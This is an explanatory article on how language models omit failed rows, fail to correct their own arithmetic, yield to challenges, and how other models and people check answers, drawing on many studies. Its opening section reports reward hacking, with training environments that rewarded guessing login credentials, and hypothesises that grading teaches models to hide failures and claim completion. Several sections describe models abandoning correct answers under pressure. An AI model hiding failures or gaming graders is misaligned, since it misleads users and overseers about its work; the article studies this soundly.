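One hypothesis is that models leave out failures because training rewards answers that look complete. After a model learns from text, it is typically trained further using scores that people or software give its answers, and it becomes more likely to produce the kinds that score well. If graders can't easily see what is missing, they may score a tidy table that omits the failures higher than one with nine rows marked "failed".

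A simple calculation shows when this would happen. Suppose an answer that looks complete and correct earns 1 point, and an answer that openly lists its failures earns h points. If the grader notices missing rows with probability q and then awards nothing, leaving them out earns 1 − q on average. Omission therefore pays whenever

1 − q > h

If the open answer earns 0.6, omission pays unless the grader notices the gap at least 40% of the time.

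There is good evidence that training can reward the wrong behavior by accident. Anthropic found that some of its training environments for computer use had rewarded guessing login credentials, and that related exploits then appeared in environments outside the training set. The model's reasoning also mentioned a grader in most long coding episodes at the start of this stage of training, although Anthropic doesn't think the model exploited the grader in most of them.

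However, none of this involves dropped rows. No known experiment has trained the same model with and without credit for admitting failures and then counted the omissions. The small sorting models of Zhao and colleagues learned only from correct examples, without a grader, and still lost some of their inputs, so the hypothesis isn't needed to explain items lost in copying. It is more plausible for concealed failures such as the column of row numbers, where a grader that checked only whether the code ran would have scored the bad answer higher. The fall in false completion claims at Anthropic doesn't count against the hypothesis, because better grading could have caused it.

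### How omission lowers the visible error rate

Whatever the cause, leaving out failures makes the rest of the table look more accurate. If f of n conversions fail and the model drops d of the failed ones, the error rate among the visible rows is

(f − d) / (n − d)

Take 100 conversions, of which 12 fail:

| Failed rows dropped | Rows shown | Wrong rows shown | Visible error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
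| 0 | 100 | 12 | 12% |
| 3 | 97 | 9 | 9.3% |
| 6 | 94 | 6 | 6.4% |
| 9 | 91 | 3 | 3.3% |
| 12 | 88 | 0 | 0% |

The model did 88% of the task correctly in every line of this table. When the output omits nine failures, someone who checks every visible row finds only 3 errors in 91 and may conclude that the model is about 97% accurate.

If the model instead loses nine rows at random, about one of them will be a failure, and the error rate among the visible rows stays at around 12%. The user gets about 80 correct rows instead of 88, but checking the visible rows still gives a fair estimate of how often the model's conversions fail.

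In practice, omissions may fall between these extremes, because an item that is hard to convert may also be easy to skip. In the constructed table, for example, only one of the six visible items, D, is on the wrong side of the 50 kg limit, an error rate of 17%. Counting the missing item F as a failure raises the rate to two out of seven, or 29%.

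## Does a model correct itself, unprompted or when told?

Language models often correct a wrong calculation in working they are given, but they correct their own less reliably. When a user objects to an answer, the result depends on the model and on how much the objection reveals. Some models repeat most of their wrong answers, and others abandon many correct ones.

Take the constructed table, where the model used 0.45 instead of 0.45359 for item D and put 111 pounds at 49.95 kg. If the user objects, the model might respond in any of these ways:

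- It repairs the error by going back to 0.45359, and gets 50.35 kg.
- It repeats the method, multiplies by 0.45 again and confirms 49.95 kg.
- It agrees in words only. It apologizes for the wrong factor and then gives 49.95 kg again.
- It abandons a correct answer. This could happen if the user objected to item C by mistake and the model changed 43.54 kg, which was right.

A repair can also be incomplete. If the model corrects D but leaves E and G as they are, two wrong figures remain.

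Even a corrected figure doesn't prove that the model fixed its method. In a transcript in *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025), ChatGPT gave the mean of some scores as 11. When the student asked if it should be 12.167, ChatGPT apologized and agreed. It may have recalculated the mean or copied the student's number. Gasarch avoided this ambiguity in the digit puzzle by not revealing one of the missing solutions.

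### Errors planted in a half-finished solution

In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) tested whether models catch errors that nobody points out. They gave 13 models the first steps of solutions to school mathematics problems and asked them to finish the solutions. Each model saw both a correct and an altered opening for each problem, with 100 problems per type of alteration.

One type of alteration made an equation false, such as "9 × 4 = 15". Another changed the unit partway through without making the calculation wrong. For example, one problem asks how many hours Larry jogs in total if he jogs 30 minutes a day for 8 days. The original solution reaches 240 minutes and divides by 60 to get 4 hours. The altered solution reaches the same total in seconds, 14,400, but a model that still divides by 60 will answer 240 hours.

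| Model | Correct with original unit | Correct with changed unit | Points lost to changed unit | Points lost to false equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 98% | 2 | gained 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98% | 95% | 3 | 4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99% | 96% | 3 | gained 1 |
| Mistral Large | 97% | 96% | 1 | 8 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 97% | 92% | 5 | 5 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 96% | 90% | 6 | 6 |
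| Qwen3 235B | 100% | 93% | 7 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 99% | 91% | 8 | 7 |
| Ministral 8B | 95% | 89% | 6 | 29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87% | 80% | 7 | 35 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 85% | 74% | 11 | 56 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 97% | 77% | 20 | 25 |
| Ministral 3B | 83% | 50% | 33 | 58 |

False equations hurt the small models far more than the large ones. Size matters less when a unit is changed, and GPT-5.2 lost more points than Ministral 8B in that case. The study marks only the unit results for Ministral 3B and GPT-4o-mini as statistically significant, so the order of the other models is uncertain.

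Aravindan and Kejriwal report that false equations often led models to check their work or backtrack, but that models frequently carried unit errors through the solution without flagging them. In one problem that asked for minutes, GPT-4o-mini adopted a figure in seconds, continued the calculation and answered 9,600 seconds. In another, Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected 10,800 seconds to 180 minutes.

The reported losses from changed units may be too high, because many of the questions don't specify a unit. An answer in seconds to "How long will it take?" can be right even if it doesn't match the expected number of minutes.

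When models did repair a false equation, they didn't always point out the error. Gemini 3 Flash described "$40 − $7 = $89" as a typo and used 33. Mistral Large announced that it would correct any mistakes and also used 33, but never identified the wrong figure. Both models reached the right total.

Neither type of alteration closely resembles the error in item D, where the equation is true and the unit is right but the factor is wrong.

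### The same error in the user's text and in the model's own

In the completion tests, the errors were in material that the model received from someone else. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) compares how models treat the same error in a user's message and in their own answer. In one example, a question about what 1 + 1 makes is followed by "The answer is 3." The model replied that the answer was 2 when those words were in the user's message, but stopped without correcting them when they began its own reply.

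Tsui calls this gap the *self-correction blind spot*:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's text) / (accuracy with the error in the user's text)

A model's blind spot is the percentage by which its rate of recovering the right answer drops when the error is its own rather than a user's. A model that recovers from 60% of a user's errors but 21% of its own has a blind spot of 65%. The average was 64.5% for 14 open models that don't write long reasoning, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%.

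Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%, without further training. The models could evidently correct many of these errors but did not start checking on their own.

However, the comparison changes both whose text contains the error and whether the model starts a new turn. The model must write something after an error in the user's message, but it can stop after an error in its own answer. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the two effects.

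The 64.5% also applies to errors that the researcher inserted. When Tsui presented models' own errors as a user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models may have lacked the knowledge to catch some of the rest. Lack of knowledge wouldn't explain item D, because the model had used the right factor three rows earlier.

### An error signal inside the model

A model's internal values can contain evidence of an error before the model makes it. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) used *probes*, small programs trained to predict something from those values. They gave Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, three-digit numbers to add and read its internal values at the equals sign, just before it wrote the result.

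One set of probes predicted the first digit Gemma was about to write, and another predicted the first digit of the correct sum. The better probes of both kinds were right about 90% of the time, even though Gemma got half the sums wrong. Gemma is likely to be wrong when the two predictions disagree. Most detectors that compared the predictions, and one trained directly to spot errors, were over 90% accurate.

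Sun and colleagues think the probes are more likely to be refining partial, noisy information that Gemma fails to turn into a correct output than detecting a right answer that Gemma had already calculated but did not output.

They then used a detector on the written steps of word problems. It flagged 200 steps, 178 of them wrong and 22 right. After each flagged step, they inserted a message such as "That step looks suspicious. Let's re-do just this step:", followed by the calculation up to the equals sign. The two most successful messages each fixed 21 of the 178 wrong steps (11.8%). The least successful, labelled "detailed", fixed 11. Most of the messages left all 22 correct steps unchanged, and one made a single correct step wrong.

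Even a precise warning rarely helped. It identified the sum Gemma needed to redo but didn't provide a better way to add. This result may not hold for larger models or for multiplication, because the main experiments tested only addition, on one model with about two billion parameters.

### How much the feedback reveals

A user can tell the model that item D is wrong, explain the error ("D uses a different factor from C") or give the correction ("multiply by 0.45359237"). *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) compared feedback at similar levels of detail. The study planted errors in answers to difficult questions, mostly about mathematics and programming, and asked two models to improve the answers.

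| What the model was told | Errors repaired by Gemini 3 Flash | Errors repaired by Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Only to improve the answer | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| That there is a problem | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What the problem is | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

More specific feedback led to more repairs, particularly for the smaller model. The exact rates are less certain, since the study elsewhere gives 42.7% for Qwen with no feedback and 77.9% with the full fix. Gemini 3 Flash had also written the planted errors, which may have made them easier for it to find. These errors were changes such as a deleted detail or a reversed condition, so the rates don't measure how often models repair arithmetic errors.

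*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) let models try again up to ten times. After each wrong answer, the model received either only the message "The answer is wrong!" or a detailed explanation of its mistake. A second model wrote the explanations using the correct answer and often a full solution. The researchers masked the final answer if it appeared in an explanation.

Detailed feedback helped a lot on hard problems. With it, Llama 4 Maverick eventually solved 73.3% of the questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition, compared with about 47% when it was told only that its answer was wrong. Two versions of Claude 3.7 reached nearly perfect accuracy on five-digit multiplication after several rounds of explanations.

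Even so, the models usually stopped improving before they reached the accuracy that the feedback should have made possible. Jiang and colleagues had another model classify why Claude 3.7 never solved some questions on four of the tests. Depending on the test, it attributed 63% to 100% of these questions to Claude's failure to use clear and accurate feedback. The 100% figures may be based on very few questions, since AIME has only 30.

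The researchers could not explain these failures. The models' confidence in their first answers, the familiarity of the subject and the number of steps in the solution all failed to predict how well the models used feedback. The questions they kept getting wrong also varied from model to model. Generating 25 new answers and discarding any that the model had already tried improved accuracy, but it still fell short.

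This experiment can't show whether feedback also does harm by leading the model to change correct answers, because each question left the loop as soon as the model got it right.

### Holding on to answers and giving them up

Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026), in *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, challenged right and wrong answers alike. They gave five models 2,511 mathematics problems that have a solution and 2,600 that don't. Each answer then received one of three replies, in separate conversations:

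1. "Are you sure?"
2. "Are you sure that [the model's answer] is correct?"
3. "Shouldn't it be 36?", a number that was not the answer to any of the solvable problems.

The table gives the results for the solvable problems. Ranges cover the three replies.

| Model | Right answers kept | Wrong answers corrected | Wrong answers repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.2–99.5% | about 5–10% | 71.6–73.1% |
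| Phi-4 | 97.0–99.7% | about 5–10% | 75.0–82.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.0–98.3% | 11.8–23.5% | 56.9–58.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 70B | 56.6–69.1% | 62–70% | at most 38% |
| Mistral 7B | 63.1–92.2% | up to 62.1% | varies with the reply |

GPT-4o and Phi-4 kept almost all their answers when challenged, whether right or wrong. DeepSeek corrected most of its errors but gave up 31% to 43% of its right answers. Claude's percentages are imprecise because it had few wrong answers; the percentages are consistent with a total of only 51.

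None of the replies states that the answer is wrong, so a repeated error here is only a borderline case of failure to revise.

Claude fits the title's description of a "second-guesser" mainly on the unsolvable problems, where the right response is to decline to give a number. When the user suggested 36, Claude answered 36 in 1,127 cases. On solvable problems, it kept at least 98% of its right answers. The suggestion seems to have had more influence where Claude had no sound calculation.

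These rates also show when a challenge is worth making. Let a be the share of answers that are right at first, k the share of right answers that the model keeps, and r the share of wrong ones that it corrects. After a challenge to every answer, the accuracy is

a × k + (1 − a) × r

For DeepSeek and "Are you sure?", this comes to 0.95 × 0.566 + 0.05 × 0.66 ≈ 0.57, so accuracy falls from 95% to about 57%. Lachenmaier and colleagues report a lower average of 37% over the three replies, which doesn't fit their other figures, but the drop is large either way. On the solvable problems, GPT-4o's average accuracy stayed the same after the challenges, and the other four models did worse.

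A challenge helps on average only if the chance that the answer is wrong is greater than

(1 − k) / (1 − k + r)

That threshold is about 40% for DeepSeek and roughly 10% for Claude. Asking "Are you sure?" can therefore make sense when a figure already looks doubtful, but it is a poor habit after every answer.

False claims from an outside authority can have a similar effect. In another test, Aravindan and Kejriwal left the correct equation in the solution but added that the problem's author thought something absurd, such as 40 + 5 = 4. Accuracy fell by only 3 points on average, but by 17 for Llama 3.1 8B. Ministral 8B reinterpreted the whole problem, rather than adopting the false equation, and changed a correct 45 to 60.

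### What training has changed

Some early claims that models could correct their own reasoning came from tests in which the correction process had access to the right answers, called *oracle labels*. According to Sun and colleagues, a paper by Huang and colleagues that first appeared in 2023 found that some of the reported gains depended on these labels.

If someone who knows the correct answers challenges only DeepSeek's wrong ones, its accuracy rises from 95% to about 98%. If the same challenge follows every answer, accuracy falls to 57%. The model behaves the same way in both cases, but the first test overstates how well it corrects itself.

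Training has since changed how readily models recheck their work. Tsui counted words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait" and "But", in several collections of training examples. The median example contained none in the ordinary collections, but 30 and 170 in two large collections written by reasoning models.

Tsui then trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples with many corrections, which reduced its blind spot by 76%. Fewer than 2% of the examples were about mathematics, so the model seems to have learned a general habit of rechecking rather than new mathematics. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot even without this training.

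But a model that habitually rechecks its work can still abandon right answers. DeepSeek R1 Distill 70B, a Llama model further trained on reasoning examples, was one of the models with almost no blind spot in Tsui's tests. It also gave up many right answers after being asked "Are you sure?" in the dialogues of Lachenmaier and colleagues. The same training may have produced both behaviours, but checking this would require testing the original Llama model on the same dialogues.

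These experiments used models released in 2025 or earlier. Newer ones may respond to challenges differently.

### Flawed plans and single slips

Suppose the model had used the right factor for item D but miscalculated 111 × 0.45359 as 53.35. Repeating the multiplication would probably fix that error. To fix the wrong factor it actually used, the model would have to recheck a choice that affects several rows, then recalculate D, E and G. Even if it got each new row right 90% of the time, it would get all three right only about 73% of the time (0.9³ ≈ 0.73).

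In *Dual-Track CoT*, Patil, Ramesh and Chatterjee (2026) describe a case in which a model ignored correct feedback about its plan. They built a system from two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. One copy proposed one step at a time, and the other scored each step and wrote a hint if the score was low.

In one problem, the solving model had to find how many sticky notes someone had bought. The answer is the number used plus the number remaining, minus the number at the start. For example, with 10 notes at the start, 30 used and 5 remaining, the answer would be 25. The model instead calculated start + used − remaining, which would give 35. The evaluator's feedback was that the step didn't account for the remaining notes, but the solver kept the same formula through several retries, until the evaluator raised the step's score and accepted it.

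In another problem, the solver calculated the distance between two stops as 60 − 45 = 15 miles. The evaluator replied that the calculation should be 40 − 15 = 25, and the solver adopted it. Because this hint contained the complete answer, the solver only had to copy it, so the example doesn't show that single steps are easier to repair than plans.

Patil and colleagues suggest that hints in words may not be enough when the underlying plan has to change. Their evidence is limited because it comes from a student project with 50 problems. The evaluator also sometimes marked correct steps as wrong and pushed the solver away from a simple solution. The full system solved 36 of the 50 problems, while the original model alone, using an ordinary chain of thought, solved 39.

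*Feedback Friction* offers some indirect support. One of its tasks was to multiply five-digit numbers as if they were written in base 16, where 15 × 15 is 1B9, so a model has to replace its usual rules at every step. No model exceeded 20% accuracy after ten rounds of detailed feedback, although Claude had become nearly perfect at ordinary multiplication. However, the base-16 task is harder than ordinary multiplication, and the model that wrote the feedback was also imperfect at base 16. Jiang and colleagues found almost no link between the number of steps in a solution and resistance to feedback, so length alone doesn't explain the difficulty.

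Earlier messages in a conversation may make it harder for a model to replace its plan. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) examined dialogues in which the user considers changing a requirement and then either rejects or adopts the change. It analyzed problems that ten models had solved in their original form but got wrong after this exchange. When the user had rejected the change, 59.6% of the wrong answers still contained it, and when the user had adopted the change, 31.0% still contained the old requirement.

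The figures were higher in mathematics, at 67.7% and 47.9%. The study suggests this is because changing one number can require a model to recalculate several intermediate results. These are shares of wrong answers, so they don't measure how often models fail after a correction. But they make it plausible that 0.45 could reappear in a table after the user has replaced it.

### Starting a fresh conversation

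If earlier material interferes with a correction, a user might do better to start a new conversation. No known study directly compares this with correcting the model in the same conversation, but *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) cites research showing that models commit to early misinterpretations and struggle to recover, and suggests that they may rely too heavily on earlier mistakes.

One way to start again is to paste the finished table into a new conversation and ask the model to check it. This puts the error in the user's message, where models without long reasoning are more likely to correct it. But Tsui found that this exposed only a small share of models' own errors. The rows with 0.45 would also still be in the input, so the model could copy from them again.

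The other way is to give the model only the original weights and the exact factor. This removes the bad rows and specifies which number to use, but it also discards everything else the user has explained. That loss matters more in a long conversation than in a table of seven weights. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* proposes keeping the conversation, locating the steps that are probably invalid and repairing only those.

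Starting a new conversation is least likely to help when the old one didn't cause the error. In the sticky-note example, the model got the relationship between the quantities wrong from the beginning, and it could easily choose the same formula again.

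## Why is the error hard to see by reading the answer?

Users ask for a correction only if they suspect an error, and a wrong calculation often gives them no reason to suspect one. The figure can be a plausible size, the steps in order and the wording confident, and the answer may even end with a claim that the result was verified.

Checking whether an answer is a plausible size catches only large errors. Grok 3's figure for Luxembourg's income in yen had one wrong digit. In the constructed table, every weight that the model multiplied by 0.45 is within 1% of the correct value.

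Orderly steps are weak evidence too. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had experts check open models' solutions to mathematics problems. Among solutions with the right final answer, the experts found a faulty step in 3.5% of those to school problems and 51.8% of those to the hardest competition problems. The written steps may also differ from the computation that produced the answer.

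A model can sound confident when its answer is wrong. ChatGPT declared its list of solutions to the digit puzzle complete when two were missing. A model may also recheck its work without improving the answer. For *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), people labelled the passages in which reasoning models re-examined their own work. About 68% of these did not help the model reach the right answer.

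### Medical calculations marked step by step

Grading only the final number can hide a wrong method. *From Scores to Steps* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2025) regraded MedCalc-Bench, a test in which a model reads a patient's notes and calculates a clinical value such as kidney function. The original grading accepted any answer within 5% of the correct one.

The researchers first cleaned the data. With the help of clinicians, they removed 108 of the 1,048 cases, leaving 940. Then they had a DeepSeek model mark four things separately:

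1. Does the answer use the right formula or scoring rule?
2. Are the patient's values copied correctly from the notes?
3. Is the arithmetic right?
4. Does the final answer match the reference?

A case counted as correct only if all four were right. This rule lowered the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o from 62.7% to 43.6%. The other seven models, all smaller or open, scored between about 3% and 37% when they wrote out their reasoning.

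The new marking also narrowed the margin for the final number, so the 19-point fall doesn't measure wrong methods alone. It isn't clear how much narrower the margin was, because the paper describes a margin of 0.005 for answers with two decimals, but the printed instructions to the marking model allow answers rounded to the nearest whole number. The marking model can also be wrong. In a sample of 46 answers, its marks matched those of medical experts 90% of the time for the formula and 78% for the copied values.

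Wang and colleagues also counted errors by type, and one answer could contain several. For Llama 3.1 8B, they found 757 formula errors, 426 arithmetic errors, 301 wrongly copied values and 204 unit conversion errors. A reader who repeated only the arithmetic would have missed the formula errors, which were the most common type.

### How a wrong formula earns the mark

One of the cases shows how this happens. High blood sugar lowers the sodium reading in a blood test, so doctors correct for it. The patient's sodium was 127 and his glucose 527, and the question specified this formula:

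127 + 0.024 × (527 − 100) = 137.25

The model used a different coefficient and forgot to subtract 100:

127 + 0.016 × 527 = 135.43

The answer's multiplication and addition are correct, and its result is only 1.3% too low. The original marking accepted any result from 130.39 to 144.11, so this answer passed.

The 5% margin was generous because most of the answer is the sodium reading, which the model only had to copy. The formula's correction makes up 10.25 of the 137.25 total, and the margin is 6.86, about two-thirds of that correction. The model's correction was 18% too low and passed, and a formula that produced a third of the right correction would have passed too.

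The constructed table would score even higher under this marking. All six visible weights are within 5% of the correct values, including the weight for item D, which has the wrong label. Readers often apply a similar, unstated margin when they judge whether a number looks about right.

### How well other models find the errors

A user might ask a second model to check the answer by reading it. Researchers test this by giving models a mix of sound and flawed solutions. The rates that matter are the share of flawed solutions the model catches and the share of sound ones it wrongly flags.

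In *ProcessBench*, a model has to find the first faulty step in a solution or report that there is none. It has 3,400 solutions, written by models that are now old. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), by Kong, Wu and colleagues, is a newer test with 888 model-written proofs at university and doctoral level. The table gives results from both.

| Test | Model doing the checking | Flawed solutions caught | Sound solutions wrongly flagged |
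|---|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench, school problems | GPT-4o | 70% | 9% |
| ProcessBench, school problems | o1-mini | 89% | 2% |
| ProcessBench, hardest problems | GPT-4o | 45% | 34% |
| ProcessBench, hardest problems | o1-mini | 75% | 8% |
| AdvancedMathBench | GPT-5.5 | 73% | 21% |
| AdvancedMathBench | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 71% | 22% |
| AdvancedMathBench | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 49% | 6% |
| AdvancedMathBench | Claude Opus 4.8 | 38% | 4% |

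The two tests aren't directly comparable because *ProcessBench* credits a model only for naming the right step, while the figures for *AdvancedMathBench* count any rejection of the proof. When Kong and colleagues also required a sound explanation of what was wrong, GPT-5.5's rate fell from 73% to 55%. They had also selected proofs on which a checking model gave inconsistent verdicts, so models would probably do better on ordinary proofs, and better still on a table of weights.

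A model that wrote proofs well didn't always check them well. Claude Opus 4.8 ranked second to GPT-5.5 at writing the undergraduate proofs, but it caught the smallest share of flawed proofs of any model tested.

If one answer in five is wrong and a model checks answers at these rates, about 14% of the answers Claude accepts would still be wrong. For GPT-5.5 the figure would be about 8%, but GPT-5.5 would also flag a fifth of the correct answers as wrong.

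A low number of missed errors means little by itself, because a model can get one by rejecting almost everything. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 accepted only 27 of 103 correct proofs, while Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 91.

Long answers are harder to check. DeltaBench, a test by He and colleagues, contains 1,236 solutions written by reasoning models. The solutions average about 4,400 tokens, and the task is to find every faulty section. GPT-4 Turbo had the best combined score of the models they tested. On average it found 57% of the faulty sections, but only 37% of the sections it flagged were faulty. Scores dropped as the solutions got longer. DeepSeek R1 did worse on its own solutions than on those of other models.

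Most models were best at recognizing calculation errors and worst at recognizing strategy errors. The switch to 0.45 may be one of the errors that are harder to recognize, since it involves no miscalculation.

The layout of a solution can mislead a model as well. Mazdarani and Toxtli (2026), in *Beyond the Answer Key*, asked three open models to judge solutions to simple equations such as 4x + 7 = 2x − 5. A standard solution collects the terms and gets x = −6. An unusual but valid one might first double both sides:

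8x + 14 = 4x − 10, so 4x = −24 and x = −6

The models accepted 92% to 98% of the valid standard solutions but rejected 76% to 85% of the valid unusual ones. A third of the unusual solutions involved squaring both sides or multiplying by an expression containing x, which can introduce false roots, so some suspicion of those solutions is reasonable. But even if the most lenient model rejected all of them, it also rejected about 63% of the other unusual solutions, so the models seem to have treated unfamiliar steps as wrong.

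The models also had trouble finding the errors in unusual solutions. GPT-OSS 20B identified the first wrong line in 98% of the standard solutions with a wrong answer and in 23% of the unusual ones. A vague warning that something is wrong is less useful than identifying the wrong line, and it can lead the user to change a correct line.

### Checkers that miss the same errors

Using several models seems like an easy remedy. Suppose that three checkers each miss 20% of errors. If their misses are independent, the chance that all three miss the same error is

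0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8%

If all the checkers miss the same errors, the chance that an error gets past all of them is still 20%. The middle column in the table below shows an intermediate case in which all the checkers miss the same 10% of errors and each independently misses a ninth of the others.

| Number of checkers | Errors missed if independent | Errors missed if half are shared | Errors missed if all are shared |
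|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% | 20% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% | 20% |

In the middle case, adding checkers cannot bring the rate below 10%. Extra checkers also produce more false alarms. If three checkers each independently flag 10% of correct answers, about 27% of correct answers will get at least one flag.

Different language models share many errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would have given 33%. In a second collection, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the models chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

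Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers. More accurate models did too, even when they came from different companies, so picking the two best models is not a good way to get two independent opinions.

Kim and colleagues also used some models to mark other models' answers. The marking model's own answer served as the answer key, so it accepted a wrong answer whenever it had made the same mistake. As a result, it overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, particularly those from the same company.

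The 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong, so a second model would miss a smaller share of the first model's errors. Suppose it fails on 30% of the questions that the first got wrong. If it checks each answer by comparing it with its own, it misses 18% of the errors (0.3 × 0.6), compared with 10% if it picked at random among three wrong options. A long calculation has far more than three possible wrong answers, so two models would rarely agree by chance. They could still make the same familiar mistake, such as using 0.45 for pounds, but the multiple-choice tests can't show how often that happens.

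The same problem arises when a checker tries to refute a claim instead of marking it. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) describes a method for research in economic theory in which one model attacks the results that another proposes. It acknowledges that a flawed intermediate result would go undetected if both models accepted it. Surviving the attack is some evidence for a claim, but it shows only that the attempts so far have failed.

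### People who check each step

Human experts also find it hard to judge machine-written work. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng and colleagues asked annotators with doctoral-level mathematical training to find the first error in each solution. The annotators hesitated when they weren't sure how to solve the problem, so the researchers gave them reference solutions.

Three annotators first judged each solution, and up to two more joined if the first three disagreed. The researchers discarded about 30% of the solutions, mainly because no three of the five annotators agreed. Even among the flawed solutions that remained, the first three annotators had all named the same step in only 67% of the school problems and 48% of the hardest ones. For sound solutions, all three had agreed on 96% of the school problems and 80% of the hardest ones. Agreement is easier on a sound solution because annotators who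 find an error can still disagree about which step it is in.

In the medical study, two medically trained experts and two students from related fields each judged the same 46 answers. They all had a worked solution to compare with, and software had already checked the final number. The table shows how often pairs of judges agreed.

| Part of the answer | Two experts | An expert and a student |
|---|---|---|
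| Formula | 85% | 72% |
| Copied values | 85% | 78% |
| Arithmetic | 89% | 67% |
| Final answer | 96% | 91% |

The experts disagreed about the formula in 7 of the 46 answers, although they had the right formula to refer to. Students and experts mostly agreed on whether the final number was right, but they disagreed on the arithmetic in a third of cases. These figures measure agreement, not accuracy, and the sample is small.

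The physicians who curated MedCalc-Bench also overlooked faults, which Wang and colleagues later removed. One set of questions required a heart interval in seconds, but the answer key listed it in milliseconds. In 45 other cases with negative answers, the key reversed the limits of the accepted range, such as a lower limit of −4 and an upper limit of −5, so no answer could pass.

Both groups of annotators knew that they were looking for errors and had the solution to compare with. Someone reading a table in a chat window usually has neither advantage and would probably catch fewer errors, but these studies don't measure how many fewer.

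### What the written steps give away

When a model writes out its steps, readers can still find many errors that they would miss in a bare result. Anyone who repeats GPT-5's sum of song lengths can find the mistake, but Goldsmith's invoice total comes with no steps to check.

Models can also use the steps to find errors. Mazdarani and Toxtli included solutions in which a wrong line, such as going from 2x = −10 to x = −6, still led to the right answer. When the layout was standard, GPT-OSS 20B recognized 98% of these as flawed. In *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026), Gemini 3.1 judged 94% of the steps correctly in 100 short symbolic solutions and found the first error in 83%.

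How a checker reads a proof can greatly affect whether it finds the error. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) tested a system that strictly examines each step. The system found the fatal flaw in all 10 invalid proofs and accepted 8 of 11 valid ones. GPT-5.4 repeatedly accepted invalid proofs when it read each one as a whole. A simpler version that went through the proof sentence by sentence did too, so splitting up the text wasn't enough. The sample is very small, and a system that catches only 74% of flaws would still have about a 5% chance of finding all 10. One of the strict system's false alarms came from applying a definition literally where the human expert had relied on an unstated convention.

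If the constructed table showed the factor in each row, a reader could see the change between C and D without calculating anything. If it showed only the results, the reader could recompute a row with 0.45359. Three of the six visible rows are wrong, so recomputing one row at random has a 50% chance of exposing the error, and recomputing two has an 80% chance. The reader would have to get the factor from somewhere other than row D. Recomputing rows can't reveal that item F is missing, but counting them can.

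## Which independent checks catch these errors?

Most simple checks find at most one of the two faults in the constructed weight table. The table below shows how several common checks perform on four versions of the weight table. An "arithmetic slip" is a calculation that multiplies by the right factor but gets the wrong product, such as 53.35 kg for item D.

| Check | Switch to 0.45 after item C | 0.45 in every row | Item F missing | Arithmetic slip in one row |
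|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divide each output by its input | yes | only if the reader knows the right factor | no | yes |
| Match item labels | no | no | yes | no |
| Convert back with the official factor | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Check the units | no | no | no | no |
| Cast out nines | no | no | no | usually, if the product is unrounded |
| Recompute a few visible rows | if the sample includes a wrong row | yes | no | if the sample includes that row |
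| Recompute the original list with a sound program | yes | yes | yes | yes |

### Dividing each output by its input

If a table uses one conversion factor throughout, every output divided by its input should give that factor. For the six visible rows:

- A: 18.14 ÷ 40 = 0.4535
- B: 34.02 ÷ 75 = 0.4536
- C: 43.54 ÷ 96 = 0.4535
- D: 49.95 ÷ 111 = 0.4500
- E: 58.50 ÷ 130 = 0.4500
- G: 67.50 ÷ 150 = 0.4500

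The first three ratios differ slightly because of rounding. An output with two decimals can be off by 0.005 kg, which changes the ratio for item A by up to 0.005 ÷ 40 ≈ 0.0001. The fall to 0.4500 is about 30 times larger than that change.

A spreadsheet can calculate the ratio for each row in one extra column, and the reader can notice a changed factor without knowing the right one. If the model had used 0.45 in every row, though, the ratios would all agree and the table would look correct.

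The check also needs enough decimal places. Rounded to whole kilograms, items D, E and G come to 50, 59 and 68 with either factor, so the switch would not show in the figures.

Some conversions need a different version of the check. Temperatures of 10 and 20 °C are 50 and 68 °F, so the ratios are 5 and 3.4 even though both conversions are right. For temperatures, the ratio of the differences is constant, and here it is (68 − 50) ÷ (20 − 10) = 1.8. For miles per US gallon and litres per 100 kilometres, the product of the two figures should always be about 235.2.

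### Matching labels and totals

Crossing each label in the output off the input list reveals dropped cases. If the input has seven items and the output omits F, F is the only label left on the list. Comparing only the counts is weaker, because a table that omits F but lists D twice still has seven rows.

This check works only if every item has its own label. It also doesn't check the values, so a row with an invented figure passes. An equation has no list of solutions to match against, so the equivalent check is an exhaustive search. Gasarch's digit puzzle has nine possible values for A and ten for each of the other four digits, or 90,000 combinations, which a program can try in moments.

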